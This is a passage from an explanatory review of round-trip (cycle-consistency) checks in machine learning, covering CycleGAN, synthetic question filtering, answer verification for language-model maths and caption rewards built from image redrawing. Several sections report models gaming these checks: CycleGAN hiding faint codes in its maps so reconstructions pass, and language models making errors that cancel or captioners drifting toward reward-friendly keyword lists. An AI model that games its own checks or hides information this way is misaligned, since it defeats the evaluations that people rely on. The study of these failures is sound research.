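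$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\lVert G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x)) \rVert_1$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, is too small to see, but it was enough to bring $V$, averaged over 50 photographs, close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over patches two or more pixels wide, had very little effect. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in faint variation between neighbouring pixels, not in the visible map.

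The hidden code had some structure. Pasting a tree onto a grass field in the photograph slightly changed the generated map, even far from the tree. Pasting the tree somewhere else in the original photograph gave a second set of changes. When both sets were added to the original map, the network that converts maps back into photographs drew both trees. But adding one set to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the signal for "tree" depended on its surroundings.

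Chu and colleagues could also choose the photograph. They picked a target photograph $x^*$, started from an unrelated map, and adjusted the map's pixels step by step to bring the reader's output closer to the target:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \lVert G(y) - x^* \rVert$$

This worked from almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. A map of one place could therefore yield a convincing photograph of another, and a round-trip test on that photograph would give the map a high score. The alteration needed also shrank as CycleGAN trained, so training was making the map-to-photograph network more sensitive to the hidden code.

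### Why training rewards the hidden signal

Faint changes to an image can store a lot of data. A 256 by 256 image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 196,608 values in all. If each value stores one bit by moving up or down a single brightness level, the image can hold 196,608 bits, or 24 KiB. The uncompressed photograph takes 192 KiB, so it would have to shrink to an eighth of its size to fit. JPEG can often do this with little visible loss. Engineers have also built networks to hide images deliberately. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes an early one, by Baluja, that embeds a full-colour image in another of the same resolution.

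The cycle loss rewards using this capacity. Suppose that half of all roofs are white (1) and half are black (0), and that a correct map shows them all in the same grey. The map then gives the reader no information about a roof's colour, so whatever shade it paints, its average error is 0.5, which the objective multiplies by ten. If the writer makes the grey one level darker for black roofs, the error can drop to zero. The change adds no penalty unless the discriminator learns to detect it. As with the Turkish pronouns, a correct intermediate can't earn a perfect score, so training favours an incorrect one that can. The same is true whenever the target format holds less detail than the source.

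Either image format can lack detail that the other has. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, point out that aerial photographs have no place names printed on them, yet a system trained with a cycle loss can turn a map into a normal-looking photograph and back with the right town names. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found hidden signals even when no detail had to be lost. They trained CycleGAN to turn renderings of one actor into renderings of another, with the same actions, lighting and background, and the reconstructions still depended on a faint signal. Hiding information is necessary for a high score when the target format has less detail, but sometimes it may just be easier to learn than the intended conversion.

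### Noise, palettes and filters

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. The first adds random noise to the translated picture during training, before the reconstructing network receives it, so that a faint code no longer helps. The second adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction.

They also devised a test for label maps, which should contain only a fixed palette of colours. The test replaces each pixel with the nearest palette colour, which leaves the labels intact but erases any faint variation. If the reader was using only the labels, the reconstruction should be about as good as before. The table shows how much the error rose, the sensitivity to noise, and the overlap between the generated and true label maps (1 is a perfect match).

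| Training | Overlap with the true map | Rise in error after palette test | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game scenes, CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 |
| Video game scenes, with noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 |
| Video game scenes, with guess discriminator | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs, CycleGAN | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
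| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences reduced the hiding, but the maps improved only slightly. A system trained on matched pairs reached an overlap of 0.337 on the game scenes and 0.234 on the aerial photographs. Noise helped more with the two actors, cutting the translation error by about a third.

The evidence for the guess discriminator is weaker than the table suggests. The discriminator couldn't distinguish a perfect reconstruction from the original, even if the translated image contained hidden information about the source, so it isn't clear why it should discourage hiding. Bashkirova and colleagues also reduced the weight on the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2 in those runs, which by itself weakens the incentive to hide information. The noise results for aerial photographs and for the actors are the clearest because the weight stayed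 at 10.

Two of their examples show different forms a false pass can take. In one game scene, plain CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet rebuilt it perfectly from the hidden signal. In another, the version with the guess discriminator was given a green and white truck unlike any in its training data. It labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, and the network that translates back turned these labels into a rough likeness of the truck. Neither noise nor the palette test would catch this, because the wrong labels themselves encoded the truck's colours in the visible part of the map.

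Hidden signals can also lead to mislabelled training data. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei from masks, which are drawings of where the nuclei should be. In one case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but translating it back recovered almost the whole mask. The discriminator was unlikely to reject the image, because a microscope image with a few nuclei missing looks just as real. But the researchers wanted to use the images and masks to train a network to find nuclei, and the masks marked nuclei that were missing from the images.

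Their solution was to remove the finest half of the detail from each image before translating it back. The network trained on the results then had an F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, of 74.0% on real images, up from 68.6%. Under a stricter rule for what counts as a match, the score rose from 43.3% to 67.4%. *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) puts a denoising network between the two generators. That method did about as well on the first measure (74.7%) and slightly worse on the second (62.4%). Adding noise gave an average of only 50.3% on the first measure, with very large differences between runs. Even with the filter, the generated images omitted some of the nuclei in the original mask. But the rebuilt mask now omitted them too, so comparing it with the original would reveal the error.

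Wu and colleagues instead gave the extra information a separate channel, an approach similar to one that Chu and colleagues had suggested. The channel carries whatever has no counterpart in the other kind of picture, while added noise prevents the networks from hiding that information in the output. This also reduced invented details. When most of the target scans in training contained tumours, CycleGAN drew tumours into scans of healthy brains at a rate of 21.9 pixels in every 10,000, compared with 1.1 when the separate channel was used.

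### Many solutions with the same score

Removing the hidden signal doesn't make the visible translation correct. The CycleGAN paper reports that the model sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, the same kind of error as the translator that swaps "left" and "right". Adding noise won't disrupt such a swap, because the swap covers whole regions of the map.

Moriakov and colleagues proved that a perfect pair, $F$ and $G$, can be converted into other perfect pairs that match the photographs with different maps. Let $\varphi$ be any reshuffling of the photographs that preserves their overall statistics. Then $F' = F \circ \varphi$ and $G' = \varphi^{-1} \circ G$ are also a perfect pair. The reshuffling cancels on the return trip, as in the relabelling proof, and the discriminators can't separate $F'$ from $F$ because both produce the same maps equally often, only for different photographs.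 Real photographs vary continuously in lighting and object size, and such data allow infinitely many of these reshufflings. Many may be smooth enough for a neural network to learn. When Moriakov and colleagues tested CycleGAN on handwritten digits, it learned a reshuffling that turned 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

Moriakov and colleagues also tested brain scans, where a mirror image looks about as plausible as the original. Flipping CycleGAN's output left to right raised its loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although the flipped scans had roughly seven times the squared error. A common remedy is to add an identity loss, which penalises a generator for altering a picture that is already of the target kind. CycleGAN's developers had used one to stop it turning Monet's daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets. With an identity loss, flipping the brain scans raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, a much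 larger penalty for the wrong orientation. But the unflipped scans became only slightly more accurate, and the remedy works less well when the two kinds of picture are very different. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for such pictures in critical tasks like medical imaging.

### Newer image models

Developers have also applied the cycle loss to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps and have largely replaced systems like CycleGAN. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses the loss with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example to turn daytime driving scenes into night-time ones. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss its original weight of 10, and its tasks include translating between maps and satellite photographs. *When Recovery Matters* (2026) adds a similar loss to an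 image-editing model to discourage needless changes to the source.

Training therefore still rewards hiding information, but it is unclear whether these models do it. Zou and colleagues score their photographs on realism, which a faint signal would barely affect. Their cycle loss also compares internal representations instead of finished pictures, so a code could develop in those representations without reaching the output. Chu and colleagues' noise test would be an easy way to check the finished pictures.

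Another check is to use an independent reader, but this has a limitation with images. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) found that independently trained decoders could partly reveal pictures hidden by networks not used in their training, with success varying by the type of network. These decoders were trained to find hidden pictures, unlike an ordinary map-to-photograph network. Still, a reader that has learned from other models' hidden signals may not be independent, even if it never trained with the writer.

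## Recovering the question from the answer

An answer usually leaves out nearly all of its question. The number 7 answers "What is 3 + 4?", "What is 10 − 3?" and "How many days are there in a week?", so a reader with only the 7 can't know which of these somebody asked. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with 8, which could be the number of balls in a box or the atomic number of oxygen.

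Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 gives 10,000 possible questions but only 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198. A reader that always turns the same answer into the same question can return at most 199 different questions, so it recovers less than 2% of the 10,000 even if every answer is correct. If the reader is also given the first number, it can recover the second from any correct answer by subtracting.

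So a reader can recover a question from its answer only with additional information. Researchers have supplied the passage or picture the question is about, the working behind the answer, or the rest of the question. Which mistakes go unnoticed depends on what they supplied.

### Filtering machine-written questions

Reading-comprehension systems answer a question about a passage by picking out a phrase from it. They learn from question-answer pairs, which are expensive for people to write. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) had models write the pairs and used a round trip to discard bad ones. In this round trip, the input is an answer and the intermediate is a question.

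One model picks a likely answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series. A second model writes a question for that answer, such as "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third model answers the question from the passage without seeing the chosen answer. The method keeps the question and answer only if the two models' answers match.

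Alberti and colleagues ran this on 8 million Wikipedia passages with two sets of models, one trained on SQuAD2, whose questions annotators wrote about Wikipedia passages, and the other on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The filter kept 2.4 million pairs from the SQuAD2 models, discarding 70%, and 3.2 million from the Natural Questions models, discarding 60%. Pretraining on the remaining pairs, along with some unanswerable questions, raised the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD2 from 80.0% to 82.0%, and the F1 score on Natural Questions short answers from 52.1 to 53.9. Models pretrained on unfiltered pairs scored lower, so the filter accounts for some of the gain.

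Even so, when Alberti and colleagues checked some pairs by hand, only 39% of 46 surviving pairs were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Combined with the discard rates, these figures imply that the filter passed roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong pairs and discarded 40% to 50% of the right ones. The samples are small, so these are rough estimates.

One likely reason is that the third model had trained only on questions that the passage answers, so it always returned an answer. If 1903 is the only year in the passage, "When did Pittsburgh first win the World Series?" will probably also get "1903". The pair is then kept, even though Pittsburgh lost that year and first won in 1909.

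*Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a different, preferably stronger model for the check. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) instead had GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time. That is convenient, but a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it the same way again.

### Rewording questions about pictures

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, wanted systems that answer questions about pictures to give the same answer however someone words the question. Their system answers a question $Q$ with $A'$, generates a new question $Q'$ from the picture and $A'$, then answers the new question with $A''$. Training minimises three errors together:

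$$\text{total error} = e(A', A) + e(Q', Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e(A'', A)$$

Here $e$ measures how far an output is from its target, and $A$ is the correct answer, supplied by people. Using human answers prevents the two models from developing a private code, such as swapping "yes" and "no", because the first term would penalise it.

An answer like "yes" fits many questions about any picture, so Shah and colleagues also give the question generator the answering model's attention to each part of the picture and the probability it assigned to every possible answer. If the question was about a dog's collar, attention to the dog's neck is a strong hint. Such hints improve the rewordings, but they also let information about the question reach the generator without passing through the answer. A good match between $Q$ and $Q'$ is therefore weak evidence that the answer was right.

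The cycle needed two safeguards. Shah and colleagues switched it on only after 5,500 training steps, because two poorly trained models could "cheat" by both producing bad outputs. They also kept a generated question only if the system answered it correctly or it closely resembled the original. Training with this second safeguard raised the accuracy of three existing systems by 0.2 to 1.3 points, whereas training without it lowered their accuracy by 3.3 to 4.7 points.

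Stability across rewordings improved more. People reworded each of 40,504 questions in three ways, and the researchers counted how often a system answered all four versions correctly. The score rose from 39.5% to 44.3% for Pythia, a version of the system that won a 2018 competition, and from 39.9% to 48.2% for another system, BAN.

### Choosing between solutions

For mathematical problems, the reader can have the working as well as the answer. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, use this to choose between solutions from small language models. The standard method is to sample several solutions and take the most common answer, but small models often disagree with themselves so much that no answer has a majority. CCQA works as follows:

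1. The model writes several solutions, normally five, each with its working and an answer.
2. If at least three of the five agree, CCQA returns their answer.
3. Otherwise, a second model reads each solution and writes the question it seems to be solving.
4. CCQA compares each regenerated question with the original and returns the answer whose question is closest.

The similarity score is 0.4 times BLEU plus 0.6 times the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The second model is a version of Flan-T5 with about 250 million parameters, trained on question-answer pairs to generate the question from the answer.

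Kim and Yoon tested eight models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Majority vote | CCQA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 66.0% | 67.4% |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 44.5% | 45.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 52.9% | 53.7% |
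| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 53.6% | 53.8% |

CCQA did better than voting in 36 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in seven and did worse in five. The largest gain was 5 percentage points, or nine of 180 problems, for Llama-3.2-3B on MultiArith.

The gains are small partly because CCQA changes nothing when there is a majority answer. But it also had limited success when there wasn't one. On the 36% of GSM8K problems without a majority, voting chose the right answer 19% of the time and CCQA 22%. On StrategyQA, CCQA raised accuracy in such cases from 37% to 48%, but random guessing would do about as well on yes/no questions.

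The advantage over voting persisted as Kim and Yoon increased the number of solutions to ten. The choice of question writer mattered a great deal. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B often wrote something irrelevant, even after extra training. The 0.4 and 0.6 weights came from a search for the best results across the reasoning benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores slightly.

Flan-T5 can also correct a solution's error when it regenerates the question. In one of Kim and Yoon's examples, a solution about strawberry weights concludes that Marco himself "must have weighed" 19 pounds, but the regenerated question asks for the weight of Marco's strawberries.

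### One sum, two checks

Suppose the question is "A shelf holds 27 novels and 15 atlases. How many books does it hold?" A model fails to carry the 1 and writes, "There are 27 novels and 15 atlases on the shelf. 27 + 15 = 32, so it holds 32 books."

This solution passes falsely because its first sentence copies the question. The regenerated question therefore matches the original perfectly, just as it would for a correct solution. In CCQA's published algorithm, the question writer receives only the working, without the final answer, and its prompt for arithmetic requires it to preserve every number exactly. A correct solution that read only "27 + 15 = 42" would probably score worse, because the question writer would have to guess at the books and the shelf.

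An error before the last step of a long solution may make the regenerated problem match the original less closely, but an error in the last step does not. When Flan-T5 regenerated a problem about selling eggs, it included the nine eggs left to sell, a number worked out in the solution. A wrong number there would have made the match slightly worse.

The other check hides a number in the question and tries to recover it from the proposed answer: "A shelf holds $x$ novels and 15 atlases. How many books does it hold? If the answer is 32, what is $x$?" Solving for $x$ gives 17, but the hidden number was 27, so 32 is wrong. The correct answer, 42, gives 27.

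But hiding a number can miss an error that regenerating the question would catch. Suppose the question asks how many *more* novels than atlases there are, and the model adds the numbers instead of subtracting. If it makes the same mistake when solving for the hidden number, it solves $x + 15 = 42$ and correctly recovers 27. The two misreadings cancel, like the two swaps of "left" and "right" in translation. But the working describes a total, so a question regenerated from it would ask for a total, unlike the original.

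| Question | Proposed answer | Regenerated question | Recovered number (should be 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many books? | 42, correct | Matches | 27 |
| How many books? | 32, added wrongly | Matches | 17 |
| How many more novels? | 42, added instead of subtracting | Asks for the total | 27 if the reader also adds, 57 if it subtracts |

Checking each step of a solution has a similar limitation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which studies such checks, acknowledges that they can't establish whether the solution addresses the intended problem.

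### How well hidden numbers work

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, hid each number in a problem in turn and chose the candidate answer from which a model recovered the most hidden numbers. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. When they added the method to majority voting, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 78.0% to 78.3%.

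Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, combined the check with the vote. For each proposed answer $a$, let $P_F(a)$ be its share of the votes and $P_B(a)$ its share of the successful recoveries. They choose the answer with the highest

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{P_F(a)\, P_B(a)}$$

One of their problems asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The answer is 21, but 24 of 40 solutions gave 23, the middle number. The model then tried to recover the hidden 69 from each answer. All ten attempts starting from 21 succeeded, while all ten starting from 23 gave 75. The combined score is therefore $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.63$ for 21 and almost zero for 23, so 21 is chosen despite the majority vote. The method worked here because the model didn't repeat its mistake. If it had treated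 23 as the middle number again, it would have calculated $3 \times 23 = 69$, which matches the original question.

Across six mathematical benchmarks, using prompts with detailed worked examples, the combined method had higher average accuracy than voting, with a rise from 83.2% to 85.0% for text-davinci-003, from 86.0% to 87.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 91.6% to 91.9% for GPT-4. The hidden-number check alone did slightly better than voting for the two newer models, but worse for the oldest. For GPT-3.5, voting failed on 505 problems. In 211 of these, none of the sampled solutions was right, so choosing between them couldn't help. Of the other 294, the combined method recovered a net 54.

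Jiang and colleagues found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from correct answers as from wrong ones. A single recovery is useful but fairly weak evidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a recovery raises that chance to about 67%.

Irrelevant numbers cause another problem. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. The correct answer, $169, contains no information about Friday. Jiang and colleagues argue that such numbers do little harm, because no proposed answer is likely to recover them. But a wrong answer that counts Friday, $286, depends on the 9 hours, so a model that counts Friday again when working backward can recover all four numbers from it, whereas the correct answer determines only three.

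### Training on hidden numbers

She and colleagues turned the hidden-number check into a training reward, so that a model could learn from problems without known answers. They split a problem $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and a hidden part $x_u$. The model solves the complete problem to get an answer $y$, then uses $y$ and $x_k$ to produce $\hat{x}_u$, its attempt at the hidden part. The reward is

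$$r(x,y) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, d(x_u, \hat{x}_u)\big)$$

where $d$ is 0 if the hidden number comes back correctly and 1 if it doesn't. To avoid cases like Dana's Friday, they select hidden numbers that the answer and the rest of the problem determine uniquely. Without this selection, average accuracy after training was 3.6 points lower for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.4 points lower for Qwen3-4B.

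The best evidence for the reward is a comparison with training on the true answers. After 600 steps on the same problems, a base version of Qwen3-4B reached about 35% accuracy with either method. The same model both solves the problem and recovers the question, so training could teach it to make errors that cancel. If that happened here, it didn't noticeably lower the model's accuracy.

The gains on competition mathematics are harder to judge. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.9% to 74.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 77.1% to 84.4% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B. The benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, and the second gain is nine more correct answers out of 130. The scores are described as averages over 32 attempts per problem, yet every score for these two models corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which would be very unlikely if the scores were such averages.

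Other recent work trains models to reason backward or check answers without basing the reward on reconstruction. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) teaches a model when to reason backward, but rewards it for a correct final answer and for showing its reasoning in the required format. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) cites analyses in which most of the apparent self-checking by reasoning models had little effect on their final answers. It found that training a model to check answers also made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems did not improve its checking to a similar degree.

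## Redrawing a picture from its caption

A captioning model describes a picture, and an image generator draws a new picture from the caption. The caption leaves out most of the original, so the generator fills in the rest to make a complete picture. If the new picture resembles the original, the caption was presumably a good one.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested that presumption in *Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* DALL-E and Flamingo weren't publicly available, so they used a similar image generator, Stable Diffusion, and a similar captioner, BLIP. BLIP wrote ten captions for each picture, Stable Diffusion drew one picture from each caption, and the researchers ranked the captions by how closely the drawings matched the original. To compare two pictures, they converted both to embeddings and measured the angle between them, as SBERT does for sentences. They did this with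 CLIP, a network that learned from pictures paired with text, and again with DINO, which learned from pictures alone. The results were similar, so CLIP's training on text doesn't explain them.

Captions that led to more accurate redrawings also tended to be more similar to captions written by people. The main measure was CIDEr, which counts word sequences shared with the human captions and gives rarer sequences more weight. On NoCaps, a set of pictures that includes many unusual objects, the caption with the best redrawing averaged 80.3, compared with 74.1 for a caption taken at random. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, the gain was smaller, from 90.1 to 92.0.

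The ten captions were fairly poor, however, because Li and colleagues had BLIP choose some less likely words to get variety. When BLIP used only its most likely words, it scored 111.8 on NoCaps without any redrawing. Redrawing could identify the better captions in the batch, but even the best were much worse than what BLIP would normally write.

The same method works in reverse, with the generator drawing from a text and the captioner describing the drawing, and it makes mistakes there too. For the text "a black bottle of perfume with some floral details", the captioner described the top-ranked drawing as "a bottle of perfume surrounded by flowers". The drawing it described as "a bottle of perfume sitting on top of a table" ranked last of the five shown, although it looked more like the reference photograph than the top-ranked drawing did.

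### Measuring resemblance

CycleGAN's cycle loss compared colours pixel by pixel. This would not work here, because no caption fixes the position of every detail, and a cat redrawn slightly to the left differs from the original in thousands of pixels. Researchers instead use perceptual similarity measures, which are designed to compare pictures as people would. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures at matching positions, so it still depends heavily on layout. CLIP embeddings mostly capture what a picture is of. DreamSim, which was tuned on people's judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third, responds to layout, colour and content together and gives the foreground more weight than the background.

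### Turning redrawings into a reward

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used redrawing to label training data on a large scale:

1. Eleven captioning models described each of about 7,600 photographs in at most 77 tokens. Some were older models, included because they write short or false captions that can serve as bad examples.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 drew a picture from each caption.
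3. DreamSim compared each drawing with the photograph. In any pair of captions for the same photograph, the one with the closer drawing became the preferred caption.

For the reverse direction, four image generators each drew three pictures from a text. A captioning model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, described all twelve, and SBERT compared the descriptions with the original text. After removing duplicates, near ties and pairs in which even the better option scored badly, the researchers had 866,000 pairs across both directions, 398,000 of captions and 468,000 of pictures.

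They then trained a reward model, CycleReward, that takes a picture $x$ and a caption $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. For a preferred caption $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred caption 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The model learns only which caption is preferred, not by how much. Training it to predict the DreamSim score itself instead lowered its result on DetailCaps-4870, a test of detailed captions, from 58.0% to 41.9%.

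| Method | Agreement with RLHF-V preferences | Agreement with POVID preferences | Accuracy on DetailCaps-4870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing score alone | 58.6% | 61.2% | 56.5% |
| CycleReward, caption pairs only | 63.9% | 65.6% | 58.0% |
| CycleReward, both kinds of pair | 66.5% | 63.8% | 60.5% |

RLHF-V and POVID are collections of caption pairs with a preferred caption marked. Random guessing would pick the preferred caption half of the time, so a single redrawing is weak evidence about a single pair. The DetailCaps-4870 result also needs some care, because the scores treated as correct come from three AI models rather than people. CycleReward did less well at judging generated pictures. On a benchmark of human ratings, its best version reached 55.5%, compared with 64.1% for VQAScore, a much larger model that estimates whether a picture shows what a text describes.

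Oddly, the reward model beats the score it learned from. One possible reason is that the score varies by chance, since the same caption gives a different drawing each time. Bahng and colleagues checked this by drawing several pictures from each caption and averaging the scores. Accuracy improved up to about five drawings, then levelled off well below the reward model's.

So some of the error must be systematic. In one case, the text was "a red bird is next to a blue berry", and the two candidates were photographs of a red bird and a blue bird. The generator drew the right scene, but it put the bird in the centre of the frame, as is typical, and this layout happened to match the photograph of the blue bird better. Drawing the sentence again would probably produce a similar picture. The reward model, which compares the sentence with each photograph directly, chose correctly. Accidents of layout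 like this one probably cancel out over hundreds of thousands of training pairs, because nothing in the caption predicts them. The reward model also started out as a version of BLIP, which had already learned from pictures paired with text, so some of its accuracy may not come from redrawing.

Bahng and colleagues used CycleReward to choose the best of 250 captions that LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote for each picture. On two detailed-captioning benchmarks, this improved the captions more overall than choosing with any other measure tested. The chosen captions covered more of each picture than those chosen with VQAScore, but were less accurate.

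The pairs can also train a captioner without the reward model, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred caption in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. This raised the captioner Qwen-VL-Chat's score on DeCapBench, a test of detailed captions, from 26.5 to 30.6. Training on a similar number of judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4V raised it only to 28.0. But on MMHal, which tests for false statements and has a best score of 6, the redrawing pairs raised the score from 2.99 to only 3.11, while GPT-4V's judgments raised it to 3.32. Redrawing seems to help a captioner mention things more than it helps it avoid inventing them.

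### One kitchen, four captions

In theory, redrawing should punish inventions severely. Suppose the score were the log-probability that the generator, given caption $y$, draws exactly the original picture $x$. This can be split into two parts:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The first part is the same for every caption of a given picture. The second, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the caption raises the picture's probability, so each true detail that narrows down the possibilities adds to it. A perfect generator would never draw a lit stove from a caption that says the stove is off. If the picture shows a lit stove, its probability given that caption is therefore zero and the caption gets the worst possible score, whereas it would get partial credit under DreamSim.

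Take a photograph of a grey-haired woman in a yellow apron chopping carrots in a white kitchen. Behind her, a steel kettle stands on a lit gas stove. Here are four captions with invented but plausible similarity scores:

| Caption | Score |
|---|---|
| A woman is chopping vegetables. | 0.55 |
| A grey-haired woman in a yellow apron chops carrots in a white kitchen. Behind her, a steel kettle stands on a gas stove that is off. | 0.79 |
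| The same, but ending "on a lit gas stove" | 0.80 |
| woman, grey hair, yellow apron, carrots, white kitchen, steel kettle, gas flame, window light, 35mm photo, sharp focus | 0.82 |

The short caption is true but scores worst, because it leaves the hair, the apron and the kitchen to the generator. The false caption gets those right and loses only a little for the flame, which covers a tiny part of the picture. The short caption would still be safer for somebody who can't see the photograph. The keyword list scores best because it also specifies the light and the lens. It omits what the woman is doing, but the generator will probably draw her chopping anyway.

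The false caption can easily score higher than its corrected version. If the scores for repeated drawings of one caption have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the corrected caption's average is 0.01 higher, the false caption will still score higher in about 41% of single comparisons. Averaging five drawings of each lowers this to about 30%. If the generator puts a flame under every kettle regardless of the caption, the two captions have the same average, and more drawings won't help distinguish them.

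A more detailed caption doesn't always rank higher. In one of Bahng and colleagues' failure cases, "Broccoli soup" ranked above "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin" because the generator drew the longer caption incorrectly.

### Training the captioner on its redrawings

Li, Gu and colleagues had also tried training BLIP on reconstruction. Training on human captions alone gave a CIDEr score of 109.7 on NoCaps, and adding reconstruction raised it to 111.8. Reconstruction without human captions lowered it to 102.3. At each position in the caption, their method gave Stable Diffusion the probability BLIP assigned to every word in its vocabulary, instead of the word BLIP would have chosen. Those probabilities have far more room for a private code than a written caption does.

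Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, trained captioners on reconstruction with ordinary written captions and no human examples. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. For each picture, training works as follows:

1. The captioner writes eight different captions.
2. An image generator draws a picture from each one.
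3. DreamSim compares each drawing with the original, which gives caption $i$ a reward $R_i$.
4. Each reward becomes an "advantage", $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/s_R$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $s_R$ its standard deviation.
5. The captioner's settings change to make captions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The last step minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

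where $n$ is the number of captions and $\rho_i$ is the caption's new probability divided by its old one. The clip, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, removes any benefit from changing that probability by more than 2% in one update. The final term is a penalty that grows as the captioner moves away from its original behaviour.

GRPO needs no separate reward model or reference captions because it compares each caption with the other seven. But dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. In a group of two, captions with rewards of 0.79 and 0.80 get the same advantages as captions with rewards of 0.4 and 0.9. When the captions are about equally good, random variation between drawings could therefore have a large effect on the advantages. Krestenitis and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random starting point for all drawings of a given picture.

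They trained four captioners on about 83,000 COCO photographs, using Stable Diffusion 3 to redraw the pictures from their captions. CompreCap scores captions on the objects, attributes and relations they cover, and CapsBench has a language model answer yes/no questions about a picture from its caption.

| Captioner | CompreCap (of 100) | CapsBench (of 100) | MMHal (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 60.2 → 62.5 | 71.9 → 73.4 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
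| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.4 → 62.1 | 69.7 → 72.1 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.2 → 62.4 | 69.5 → 73.6 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.7 → 63.1 | 74.2 → 76.4 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

The gains are small but consistent. MMHal has only 96 pictures and scores answers to questions about them, so its results are indirect evidence about false details in captions. CycleCap also did better than DPO training on Bahng and colleagues' pairs, after which the 7B model scored only 62.0 on CompreCap and 74.3 on CapsBench. Much of that lead came from the choice of training photographs. When both methods used the same 7,000 or so, CycleCap scored 62.3 on CompreCap and 74.5 on CapsBench, while DPO scored 61.8 and 74.4.

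The similarity measure strongly affected what the captioner learned. With LPIPS as the reward, the 2B model's CapsBench score fell from 69.7 to 64.1 and its MMHal score from 3.63 to 3.49. CLIP gave a better MMHal score than DreamSim (3.94 against 3.71) but lower scores for caption quality.

### Captions for people or for the generator

A captioner trained this way could drift towards keyword lists like the one for the kitchen, or towards phrases that mean something only to one generator. Words leave less room for this than the faint pixel patterns CycleGAN used, but the incentive is the same. CycleCap even prompts the captioner during training to write a caption that an image generator could use to reproduce the picture.

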